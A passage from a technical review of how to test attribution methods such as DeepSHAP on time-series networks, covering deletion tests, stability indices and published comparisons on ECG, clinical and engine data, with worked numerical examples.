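Adding timestep 1 first raises the output by 0.5, and adding it second lowers the output by 0.5, so its exact Shapley value is 0. Timestep 2 has a Shapley value of 1. But in the real sequence, the head reads only the value at timestep 1. A perfect Shapley estimator would therefore fail a test that named timestep 1 as the correct answer, and an attribution that pointed to timestep 1 would fail a test that used the exact Shapley values.

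The conflict disappears if the baseline also has its marker at timestep 1. The baseline output is then 2, and timestep 1 gets the whole increase of 2. A fair test of this kind would therefore have to fix the baselines as well as the weights, and compare DeepSHAP separately with the exact Shapley values and with the timestep that the head reads.

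## Tests that remove or replace timesteps

A deletion test replaces the timesteps with the highest attributions and measures how much the output changes. If it barely changes, the network probably wasn't relying on those timesteps. The test requires only the network, so it can be used on networks trained on real patient or customer data, which don't come with the hand-written rule that tests with planted signals require.

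### How a deletion test works

1. Rank the timesteps or cells by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top share, say 10 percent, with other values such as zeros, averages or noise.
3. Run the network on the altered sequence and record the output.
4. Increase the share and repeat, which gives a curve.
5. Do the same with random orders and compare the curves.

Suppose a model's risk score for a four-hour record is 0.1 plus contributions of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0 from hours 1 to 4, and that replacing an hour removes its contribution. Correct attributions rank the hours 1, 3, 2, 4, from largest to smallest.

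| Hours replaced | Highest first | Random order, on average | Lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The output, averaged over one, two and three replacements, is 0.27 with the correct ranking and 0.50 with a random one. Attributions a tenth of the correct size would also give 0.27, because the test uses only their order.

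An insertion test starts with every hour replaced and restores the highest-ranked hours first, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. Its outputs are the values in the last column of the table, read from bottom to top.

Deletion and insertion tests can disagree. For example, the earlier network outputs the smaller of two readings, a = 3 and b = 1, and we can add a third reading, c, that it ignores. With a baseline of zeros, the Rescale rule attributes the whole output of 1 to b and nothing to a or c. Deleting b reduces the output to 0, so these attributions get a perfect deletion score even though the output also depends on a. An insertion test can reveal the error. Restoring b alone leaves the output at 0, and because a and c are tied, the test may restore c next, which also leaves the output at 0.

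Accurate attributions can also score worse than inaccurate ones in a deletion test. Suppose three hours add 1 to the model's output only if all three are present, and a fourth hour adds 0.4 by itself. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 for each of the three and 0.4 for the fourth, so the test deletes the fourth hour first. The output falls from 1.4 to 1.0, then to 0 after the next deletion. Deleting one of the other three first would have lowered it to 0.4. This happens because a deletion curve follows one order of removal, while Shapley values average over all orders.

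### Four explanations of one heartbeat

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, trained a transformer to detect right bundle branch block, a disorder of the heart's electrical conduction, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). They explained one patient's prediction with KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Shapley sampling (also called permutation sampling). The four attribution maps differed sharply. Shapley sampling highlighted one compact region, which matches a feature that cardiologists look for, while KernelSHAP's attributions were scattered.

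Some of this disagreement must be estimation error, because KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and Shapley sampling all used the average heartbeat as their baseline and so were approximating the same Shapley values. DeepSHAP used 50 random test samples as its baseline, so its map could differ from the others even without estimation error.

The match with cardiology doesn't show that Shapley sampling was right about the network, which could have learned something else. Turbé and colleagues therefore wanted a test that didn't depend on human judgement. But replacing timesteps creates unrealistic sequences, and this alone can lower the network's output. An earlier remedy, ROAR, removes the top-ranked inputs from the data and retrains the network on what remains. Turbé and colleagues object that the retrained network may use different timesteps from the original, so ROAR reveals more about the data than about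 the original network.

Their own remedy is to train the network on damaged sequences from the start. For each training batch, they randomly choose a share of the series between 0 and 80 percent and replace it with random noise, in blocks of one to seven timesteps. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, like the standardized data. The deletion test then uses the same noise.

This greatly reduces the problem, but it can't help someone testing a network already in use. Turbé and colleagues also claim too much when they conclude that a shift in the data can't cause any drop in the score. The test replaces the cells that an attribution method selected, and these may form patterns that were rare among the random blocks replaced in training.

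### DeepSHAP's rank on three kinds of network

Turbé and colleagues measure the drop as a share of the original probability S(x) of the class:

$$\tilde S(\bar x) = \frac{S(x) - S(\bar x)}{S(x)}$$

where x̄ is the damaged sequence. They replace only cells with positive attributions. Their first metric, $A_{\text{top}}$, is the area under the curve of this drop against the fraction of all cells replaced, highest attributions first. When the positive cells run out, the curve continues flat to the end, which favours methods that need few cells. For example, if a tenth of the cells have positive attributions and replacing them removes 90 percent of the probability, the flat part alone has an area of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

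The second metric also uses $A_{\text{bottom}}$, the area when the lowest positive attributions go first, which should be small:

$$F = \frac{A_{\text{top}}\,(1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}{A_{\text{top}} + (1 - A_{\text{bottom}})}$$

Turbé and colleagues call this an F1 score, but it lacks the usual factor of 2, so a perfect method would score 0.5.

They compared six methods on three datasets. In the synthetic dataset, each sample has six series of 500 timesteps, and the label depends on whether the frequencies of two short bursts add up to at least 60. FordA contains measurements from a car subsystem. The ECG dataset has 6,877 recordings, each reduced to one average heartbeat for each of the 12 leads. They applied the methods to a convolutional network, a transformer and a bidirectional LSTM. The table gives $A_{\text{top}}$, where higher is better.

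| Network | Data | DeepSHAP | DeepLIFT | Shapley sampling | Random order | DeepSHAP's rank of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | Synthetic | 0.439 | 0.381 | 0.554 | 0.302 | 3 |
| | FordA | 0.296 | 0.248 | 0.380 | 0.181 | 3 |
| | ECG | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.348 | 0.088 | 5 |
| Convolutional | Synthetic | 0.717 | 0.626 | 0.757 | 0.312 | 2 |
| | FordA | 0.487 | 0.483 | 0.499 | 0.214 | 2 |
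| | ECG | 0.465 | 0.280 | 0.341 | 0.047 | 1 |
| Transformer | Synthetic | 0.800 | 0.652 | 0.943 | 0.407 | 4 |
| | FordA | 0.330 | 0.309 | 0.650 | 0.248 | 4 |
| | ECG | 0.539 | 0.441 | 0.619 | 0.156 | 4 |

DeepSHAP beat a random order every time, but its rank depended heavily on the network. It did best on the convolutional network, where it also came first on all three datasets by the second metric.

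The software could well explain this pattern. Turbé and colleagues used Captum, whose rules cover an ordinary convolutional network but not PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers or the layer normalization in their transformer. They don't report convergence deltas, so we can't tell how much of DeepSHAP's weakness on these networks came from missing rules.

Shapley sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine cases. This suggests that estimating Shapley values more accurately helps find the timesteps a network uses, despite the counterexample above. KernelSHAP, which approximates the same values, did worse than a random order in four cases. Too few samples are again a likely cause, since a synthetic sequence has 3,000 cells.

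Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the sizes of the attributions were meaningful. They expected, for example, that replacing cells with a tenth of the total positive attribution would cause a tenth of the drop from replacing all the positive cells. None of the six methods met this standard, and the researchers concluded that attributions work more like a ranking.

Exact Shapley values would fail this check too. In the fraud model at the start, timestep 2 has a Shapley value of 0.5, which is 71 percent of the 0.7 total. Removing it first lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.3, which is 86 percent of the total drop. Some of the mismatch that Turbé and colleagues found may therefore come from interactions between timesteps rather than bad estimates.

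### When one class doesn't respond

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found that a good average score can hide a class for which the test shows nothing. They used the degradation score, which compares two orders of deletion:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{low}} - p_i^{\text{high}}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted class's probability after i steps of replacing cells, starting with either the lowest or the highest attributions, and m is the number of steps. In the four-hour example, the differences are 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the score is 0.35. A score of zero means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the cells with low attributions mattered more than those with high attributions.

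They trained two convolutional architectures, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four public datasets and computed attributions for 300 test sequences per class. They used plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and feature occlusion, which changes parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. They didn't test DeepSHAP, but the weakness they found is in the test and would affect any method's score.

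To expose differences between classes, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score. For two classes, the full penalty is half the difference between the class averages. With equal numbers in each class, the adjusted score is then simply the lower of the two class averages, so the higher one can be calculated from the published figures. These are the results for feature occlusion on InceptionTime, with zeros as the replacement:

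| Data | Average score | Lower class | Higher class (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

In one class of each dataset, the order of deletion made almost no difference. Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to associate the replacement value with one of the classes. This fits ROCKET's confident predictions for all-zero input. If a network already classifies zeros as class 0, replacing parts of a class 0 sequence with zeros won't lower the predicted probability of that class, even if the attributions are perfect.

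The mix of classes in the test sample can then determine the result. About 89 percent of the Wafer test sequences belong to one class. Without balancing the classes, the average would change from 0.278 to about 0.48 if the larger class were the responsive one, or to about 0.07 if it were the other.

Changing the replacement value can even reverse a test's result. Feature-occlusion attributions on Wafer had an average score of 0.278 when timesteps were replaced with zeros, which would support using the method. Replacing timesteps with random noise instead changed the score for the same attributions to −0.204, which would suggest that the method ranks the timesteps backwards.

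It's also possible that the attributions really are worse for one class. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) describes a way to test this on synthetic series, scoring the same attributions by deletion and against the known positions of the planted features. For real data, Baer and colleagues recommend reporting each class separately and trying replacement values that push the prediction towards different classes.

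### Contributions that cancel

Removing many cells at once can also reward the wrong ranking, because positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose a model's probability is 0.5 plus contributions of 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 from four cells, for a total of 0.7. Removing the first two cells, which have the largest effects, leaves the probability at 0.7, while removing the other two lowers it to 0.5. A test that measures the drop in probability therefore gives a higher score to a method that wrongly ranks the two small cells first than to one that ranks the cells correctly.

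Jang and colleagues argue that this has misled research on time series by favouring methods whose top-ranked cells all push in the same direction. Their solution is to remove the cells one at a time and add up the size of every change. They call this the cumulative prediction difference:

$$\text{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \big\|_1$$

F gives the probabilities of all the classes, and $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the sequence after removing the k cells with the largest absolute attributions. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over the classes, so with two classes every change counts twice. In the example, removing the first large cell lowers the probability by 0.3 and removing the second raises it by 0.3, which gives a CPD of 1.2. Removing the two small cells instead gives a CPD of 0.4.

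The companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the cells with the smallest absolute attributions first:

$$\text{CPP}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k^{\downarrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\downarrow}) \big\|_1$$

A good method has a high CPD and a low CPP.

Jang and colleagues tried this on a GRU that predicts deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of data on 32 clinical features in MIMIC-III, a hospital database. They also introduced TIMING, a version of integrated gradients that keeps random segments of the series at their real values while the rest move from the baseline. Extrmask and ContraLSP are recent methods that learn which cells to mask.

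| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 10% of cells | CPD over 50 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by absolute value | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed value | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

Lower is better in the middle column. Sorting the attributions from integrated gradients by signed value, without changing them, made it the best method in that column. Anyone comparing DeepSHAP with methods that give only positive scores therefore needs to know how the test sorted DeepSHAP's attributions.

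On the same data, Gradient SHAP had a CPD of 0.327, while DeepLIFT had only 0.142. The comparison did not include DeepSHAP. CPP also revealed a fault in some of the learned masks. They gave almost no importance to cells that lowered the prediction, so removing supposedly unimportant cells could change the output substantially.

The distinction between a network's behaviour and the rule behind the data matters here too. On a synthetic dataset called Switch-Feature, Extrmask came closer than TIMING to the rule that generated the data, with a precision score of 0.978 against the planted cells, compared with 0.926. But the cells TIMING found had more effect on the network, giving it a CPD of 0.208, compared with 0.174 for Extrmask.

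A ranking can inflate CPD by alternating between cells that raise the output and cells that lower it, because CPD adds up the size of every change in the prediction. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that methods should not use the signs of the attributions to order the cells. CPD also includes any change that occurs because deletion creates unrealistic sequences. Comparisons between networks mean little, since TIMING's CPD over 50 cells was 1.173 on a convolutional network and 0.109 on a transformer trained for the same task.

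### Replacement values that match the baseline

An attribution against a baseline of zeros estimates how the model's output changes when inputs are set to zero. A deletion test that replaces inputs with zeros measures that change, so it favours methods that used the same baseline.

For the model 2a + b with the input a = 5, b = 4, a baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of 10 and 4, so a ranks first. A baseline of (4, 0) gives 2 and 4, so b ranks first. Both sets of attributions are exact. A test that replaces inputs with zeros supports the first ranking, because removing a then has the larger effect. A test that replaces a with 4 and b with 0 supports the second.

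The results for TIMING may reflect this, since TIMING and integrated gradients both use a baseline of zeros. When Jang and colleagues removed 10 percent of the cells in MIMIC-III by setting them to zero, TIMING's CPD was 0.597, against 0.522 for Gradient SHAP. When they used average values instead, both scored 0.250. But the match with the baseline can't explain all of TIMING's advantage. On simulated boiler data, TIMING scored 1.578 against Gradient SHAP's 0.747 with zeros, and 1.259 against 0.752 with averages.

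In the comparison by Turbé and colleagues, DeepSHAP scored higher than DeepLIFT in eight of nine cases. This looks like a benefit of averaging over many baselines, but some of the advantage may come from using a background that resembled the test's replacement values. The test replaced cells with random noise that varies around the mean, as DeepSHAP's 50 real samples do, while DeepLIFT's only baseline was the mean.

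The match is sometimes appropriate. To check whether DeepSHAP ranks timesteps correctly for its own background, a user should replace them with values from that background and average the outputs. To compare methods, it's better to use several kinds of replacement, including at least one that none of the methods used as a baseline.

### Clinical models with and without attention

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III. The three tasks were to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task, they trained a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer. They explained about 1,000 samples for each of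 the nine combinations of model and task.

Their score multiplies comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the features that a method ranks as relevant. Sufficiency, as they define it, is the drop after removing those it ranks as irrelevant. A method with a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.1 would score 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

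| Method | Beat a random ranking | Beat DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer's method | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | – |

Chefer's method combines a network's attention maps, weighted by their gradients, so it applies only to the six combinations with attention. It beat integrated gradients in four of these and KernelSHAP in five. GIM changes how gradients pass through softmax, normalization and products.

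DeepLIFT beat a random ranking in every case without attention, but lost to it in three of the six cases with attention. Fan and colleagues suggest that DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer design conflicts with "self-repair" in attention, where other parts of the network compensate for a change and hide the importance of what was changed. Missing rules for attention or normalization are another plausible cause. Fan and colleagues don't report whether DeepLIFT's attributions added up to the predictions, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

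Counting wins also doesn't distinguish narrow losses from large ones. Comprehensiveness removes features together, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. The results are a reason to distrust DeepLIFT on clinical models with attention until it passes an additivity check, but they don't prove that the method itself is at fault.

DeepSHAP wasn't in the comparison. Averaging over a background set might have improved on DeepLIFT's results, but it would not have supplied missing rules.

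KernelSHAP was more reliable than DeepLIFT but very slow. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions with KernelSHAP would take 300 hours, or about 8 seconds each, and they advise against using it for such models. LIME would take 64 hours. Their ratios imply more than 40 hours for integrated gradients and about 3 for Chefer's method. A hospital that only wants to check DeepSHAP on 1,000 patients could still use KernelSHAP, which would take a little over two hours at that speed.

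## Stability under noise and retraining, and agreement between methods

A stability test computes the attributions before and after changing one thing, then compares the results. It requires no planted rule or deleted timesteps, so it can be run on any network. Interpreting the result is harder, because some changes should alter the attributions.

| What changes | What the attributions should do |
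|---|---|
| Small noise in the input | Stay about the same, unless the network itself reacts strongly |
| The window moves forward one timestep | Follow the readings to their new positions, and change where the network treats them differently |
| A new background set from the same population | Stay the same, apart from sampling error |
| The random seed used in training | Change if the new network relies on different inputs |
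| Random weights in place of trained ones | Change substantially |

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the weight-randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), where they warned that attribution maps can be independent of the model. If a map looks the same after the weights are replaced with random numbers, it can't describe what the network learned.

DeepSHAP's attributions can look fairly stable in this test because each one is a multiplier times the reading's difference from its baseline, and randomizing the weights changes only the multiplier. Suppose one reading in a 48-hour record is 10 units from its baseline and the other 47 are 1 unit away. If the random multipliers are independent and normally distributed, the unusual reading still gets the largest absolute attribution about 80 percent of the time. It is therefore worth comparing the multipliers too.

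### Noise and retraining in engine data

DeepSHAP should tolerate small input noise better than plain gradients do, because a ReLU's gradient jumps from 0 to 1 when noise switches the unit on, while its Rescale multiplier usually rises gradually. The Rescale rule would produce this stability even if it divided the credit badly.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, compared the stability of explanations with their faithfulness, using data from NASA's simulated turbofan engines. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer to predict an engine's remaining useful life (RUL) from 30 cycles of sensor readings. They explained the LSTM with integrated gradients and with occlusion, which sets short runs of one sensor's readings to zero, and the transformer with its attention weights. They reported no attribution results for the convolutional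 network, and they didn't test DeepSHAP or any other SHAP method.

These are the results for 40 test engines. The deletion column gives the change in predicted life after setting the top-ranked 20 percent of cells to zero. The insertion column gives the gap that remains after restoring only those cells to an all-zero window.

| Method | Deletion, cycles | Insertion, cycles | Rank correlation after noise | Rank correlation between seeds |
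|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 35.8 | 11.7 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 | 10.7 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 12.6 | 39.1 | 0.98 | – |

All three methods were equally stable under noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on standardized inputs, so a user who checked only noise would have had no reason to prefer one. But deleting the cells that attention ranked highest moved the prediction only about a third as far as deleting those ranked highest by the other two methods.

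The deletion results aren't a fair comparison of the methods, though, because the attention scores come from a different network. Attention also gives every sensor in a cycle the same score, so its top 20 percent is six whole cycles, while the other methods can pick out individual sensors.

The seed column compares the attributions for two LSTMs that differ only in their random seed. Nguyen and colleagues call the agreement usable but say the maps aren't interchangeable. The differences could arise because the attributions are unstable or because the two networks work differently. An engine fault usually affects several sensors, so one LSTM may learn to rely on temperature and the other on pressure, in which case faithful attributions should differ. Perfect agreement wouldn't show that a method is faithful, since a method that ignored the network would give the same attributions for both.

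A user could separate the two explanations by repeating the comparison with accurately sampled Shapley values. If those values differ as much between seeds, the networks are the likely cause. DeepSHAP should use the same background set for both networks, so that a new draw doesn't add to the disagreement. In either case, poor agreement matters to a maintenance engineer because the highlighted sensor may reflect one training run more than the condition of the engine.

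### A reliability index that includes DeepSHAP

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several stability tests in an Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). Each component measures the drift Δ, which is the average distance between the attributions before and after a change, and converts it to a score:

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

A score of 1 means that the attributions didn't change at all.

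| Component | What changes |
|---|---|
| ERI-S | Small random noise in the input |
| ERI-R | One input becomes nearly a copy of another |
| ERI-T | The sequence moves on by one timestep |
| ERI-M | The training checkpoint or random seed |
| ERI-D | The population that supplies the inputs |

One of their datasets contains EEG microstates, patterns of brain activity that hold briefly and then switch. An appendix describes the sequence as simulated. They used DeepSHAP with 100 background samples to explain a small fully connected network, so gaps in DeepSHAP's rules for recurrent or attention layers can't have affected this result.

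Sengupta and colleagues report that DeepSHAP had a low temporal score because its attributions fluctuated between adjacent windows, even where the signal changed smoothly. Attributions from integrated gradients stayed steady within each microstate. They blame the fluctuation on DeepSHAP explaining each window separately, with no smoothing over time. But integrated gradients does this too, so it can't account for the difference.

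The published numbers don't show clearly whether there was a difference in that direction. The table labels its values as drift, and the last column here converts them to scores.

| Method | Published temporal value, EEG | Score, if the value is a drift |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.0236 | 0.977 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.0121 | 0.988 |
| Random attributions | 0.0042 | 0.996 |

The text also gives integrated gradients a score of 0.977, which supports this reading. But it would mean that DeepSHAP was steadier than integrated gradients, and that random attributions were steadier than both. Other columns of the same table seem to contain scores despite the label. For example, the noise value for integrated gradients is 0.9968, and the text gives its noise score as about 0.997. If the temporal values are scores too, DeepSHAP does rank below integrated gradients, but both values are close to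 zero. One DeepSHAP value, for changes between training checkpoints on data from phone motion sensors, is −0.2885, which is impossible for either a distance or a score between 0 and 1.

The results for Norwegian electricity load are easier to interpret. The temporal values are 0.875 for DeepSHAP and 0.949 for integrated gradients, and the text confirms that the second is a score, so DeepSHAP seems to have been less stable. The model was an LSTM, so missing layer rules could have contributed.

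### Credit for redundant inputs

The redundancy test gradually turns one input into a copy of another:

$$x_j = \alpha x_i + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,Z$$

where Z is independent noise. As α approaches 1, the copy becomes exact. Sengupta and colleagues want the credit to merge into one attribution at that point. DeepSHAP's attributions merged only partly and unevenly, with scores below 0.92 on the EEG data and below 0.80 on the motion data.

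This matters for timesteps because neighbouring hours are often nearly identical. If a network uses both, a faithful attribution should credit both, but the index can penalize exact Shapley values for doing so. Suppose a network outputs a + b, both readings are 1, and the baseline is zero. Each reading has a Shapley value of 1. The test's main definition merges them by deleting b and adding its value to a, so a becomes 2 and gets an attribution of 2. The test then compares this with a's original attribution of 1, because it drops b's attribution instead of adding it to a's. The drift is 1 and the score is 0.5, although both explanations were exact.

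Sengupta and colleagues' method, MCIR, has no drift by construction. It scores each input by the information it adds once the others are known, so two exact copies both get zero. For example, if a hospital recorded a patient's heart rate twice, both copies would score zero even if the prediction depended mainly on heart rate.

A simpler remedy for DeepSHAP is to add up the attributions of nearly identical hours. In a linear network, the sum for two identical hours doesn't depend on how the weights are split between them, provided the two hours are also identical in each baseline.

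### When attributions ought to jump

Steady attributions are easier to read, but additivity limits how steady they can be. If x and x′ are consecutive inputs and the background stays the same, then

$$\sum_i \big|\phi_i(x') - \phi_i(x)\big| \;\ge\; \big|f(x') - f(x)\big|$$

because both sets of attributions are measured from the same average output. If an alarm goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in one step, the attributions have to change by at least 0.8 in total.

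Attributions may also need to change abruptly when the output stays the same. Suppose a model outputs the reading of sensor A by day and sensor B by night, and both sensors read 7 at sunset. If each baseline keeps the input's time of day and sets both sensors to zero, the correct attributions for A and B go from (7, 0) to (0, 7). The Euclidean drift for this step is 9.9, which gives a score of 0.09.

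Overlapping windows can make attributions appear to drift even when the explanation hasn't changed. If one reading gets all the credit, moving the window forward by an hour shifts the attributions from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0). Comparing them position by position gives a score of 0.41, so the windows have to be aligned by clock time first.

Sengupta and colleagues accept that attributions should change abruptly at real transitions, and they praise integrated gradients for doing so at the boundaries between microstates. But their temporal score still counts these changes as drift. They show that attributions that never change get a perfect temporal score of 1, compared with 0.21 for gradient times input. A linear model explained 87 percent of the variance using the inputs ranked highest by gradient times input, and none using those ranked highest by the constant attributions. They conclude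 that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The sunset example suggests that smoothness over time is not even necessary.

### When methods agree

Users often compare DeepSHAP with another attribution method and are reassured when the two agree. Attribution methods often disagree, as they did on the heartbeat that Turbé and colleagues explained in four ways. In *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of language models that detect dementia from transcripts, integrated gradients and Partition SHAP gave the same sign to only 11 of 20 top tokens, and chance would give about 10 if both signs were equally common. The rank correlation was 0.36, although both methods highlighted the same broad kinds of evidence.

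Two attribution methods can disagree even when both are computed correctly, because they can define a contribution differently. For f(a, b) = a²b at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the exact Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, while exact integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3.

Agreement can also mislead, because methods can share an error, as DeepLIFT and integrated gradients did in the minimum network.

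In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether agreement between methods predicts the effects of direct intervention. They used a sparse autoencoder to represent the internal activity of GPT-2, a small language model, as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a network with one hidden layer to classify film reviews as positive or negative from 116 of these features. They computed DeepSHAP attributions for this classifier with DeepExplainer, keeping the additivity check on. They also trained a linear classifier and computed its SHAP values exactly.

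For the network with a hidden layer, the rankings from DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input had pairwise correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed then increased each feature in GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

| Method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
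| DeepSHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the first two correlations with size were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The attributions weakly indicated which features mattered but did not reliably indicate their direction.

The methods probably agreed partly because all three multiply a feature's distance from its baseline by some kind of slope, and they used the same 100 background samples or their average. A ranking based only on the classifier's input weights, which leaves out this distance, had correlations of at most 0.04 with the other three.

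The experiment is weaker evidence about whether DeepSHAP was faithful to the network it explained, because the attributions described the separate classifier while the interventions measured GPT-2's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to test whether the features mattered to the language model. A feature can be useful to the classifier without affecting GPT-2's next word, so even exact Shapley values for the classifier could fail this test. The inputs were also features at a single token, not timesteps.

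*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) compares six attribution methods on a language model that classifies Alzheimer's disease from text versions of patient records. An appendix lists DeepLIFT SHAP, another name for DeepSHAP, among the six, but the main text lists layer conductance instead and discusses the results under that name. The comparison therefore can't be counted as a test of DeepSHAP.

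One of its measures, relative input stability, divides the relative change in the attributions by the relative change in the input and takes the largest result over nearby inputs. A lower score means more stable attributions. The measure considers only inputs with the same predicted class, so it doesn't penalize some of the jumps in attribution that a faithful method should make. Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients both scored about 5.6 for every class and dataset.

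Mamalakis and colleagues then trained a network to produce attributions close to a weighted average of the six methods. Combined with a sparse autoencoder, it scored 1.6 for Alzheimer's patients and 1.0 for controls, but its training objective included this measure. Averaging also can't remove an error that all six methods share, and none of the measures tested whether the language model used the highlighted text.

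## What Shapley values leave out of a sequence

Even if DeepSHAP returned the exact Shapley value of every timestep, users could still misread the result. One number per timestep can't show which timesteps interact, whether a reading matters because of when it occurred, or whether another reading could replace it.

### Timesteps that matter only together

Take two alarms that respond to a fever at 10:00 and a fast pulse at 14:00.

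| Signs present | First alarm | Second alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fast pulse only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each sign has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both alarms. But without the fever, the first alarm falls to 0.5 and the second to 0.

This happens because the Shapley value divides every joint effect equally. Let $a_A$ be the part of the output that appears only when all the timesteps in the set A are present. Then

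$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \ni i} \frac{a_A}{|A|}$$

In the fraud model at the start, timestep 1 adds 0.1 by itself, timestep 2 adds 0.4, and the two together add another 0.2. Shapley values split that extra 0.2 equally, so timestep 1 gets 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. This total doesn't show that half of it depends on timestep 2.

Some extensions of Shapley values report joint effects separately. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the Shapley-Taylor index, which scores sets of inputs as well as single ones. The n-Shapley values in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) start from ordinary Shapley values and add interactions among more and more inputs. The difficulty is the number of scores, since a 48-hour record has 1,128 pairs of hours and 17,296 triples.

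Kim and Park instead treat a group of related variables over a stretch of time as one player, which gives a joint pattern a single score rather than spreading it over many cells, but loses detail within the group. Zhao and colleagues tried the method on a forecaster with two planted signals, centred on timesteps 9 and 17. The centres calculated from the group-derived scores were 13.0 and 11.5, because the groups did not separate the two features that carried the signals.

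### Attention and additive scores

Transformers can produce interactions even when the data contain none. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) generated sequences from ten words, each with a fixed weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and set the log-odds of a positive label to the sum of the weights. They trained several networks on these sequences, then used KernelSHAP to explain inputs that repeated the word "perfect", whose weight was 1.5.

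According to the rule, every copy should get 1.5, whatever the sequence length. The attributions for a fully connected network came close to this, but those for the transformers BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short sequences and too low in long ones.

This happens because attention takes an average with weights that sum to 1, so ten identical vectors give the same result as one. Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer without position information can't represent a sum of word weights for sequences of every length, apart from trivial cases. Adding layers doesn't help. The trained transformers had position information, but their outputs still barely changed as the word was repeated.

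Suppose a transformer outputs 9 for any number of copies and 0 for an empty sequence. The copies are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share of the 9:

| Copies of "perfect" | Total under the rule | Transformer's output | Shapley value per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 18 | 9 | 0.75 |

These Shapley values are exact for the transformer. They differ from the rule because the transformer didn't learn it, so the experiment is evidence about how well Shapley values recover the rule behind the data, not about errors in KernelSHAP. The attributions could still mislead someone interested only in the transformer, because when there are three copies, each gets a value of 3, but deleting one leaves the output at 9.

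The proof compares sequences of different lengths, so it has limited bearing on DeepSHAP, which replaces words instead of removing them. If an attention head gives all L positions equal weight and the baseline word contributes 0, replacing one of L copies of a word lowers the output by exactly 1/L of its total, as the attributions predict. A forecasting model whose input is always 48 hours of readings could therefore avoid the problem, provided its attention weights don't depend on those readings.

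### Two scores for each word

Leemann and colleagues propose describing a transformer with the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM), which gives each word a value v and an importance s:

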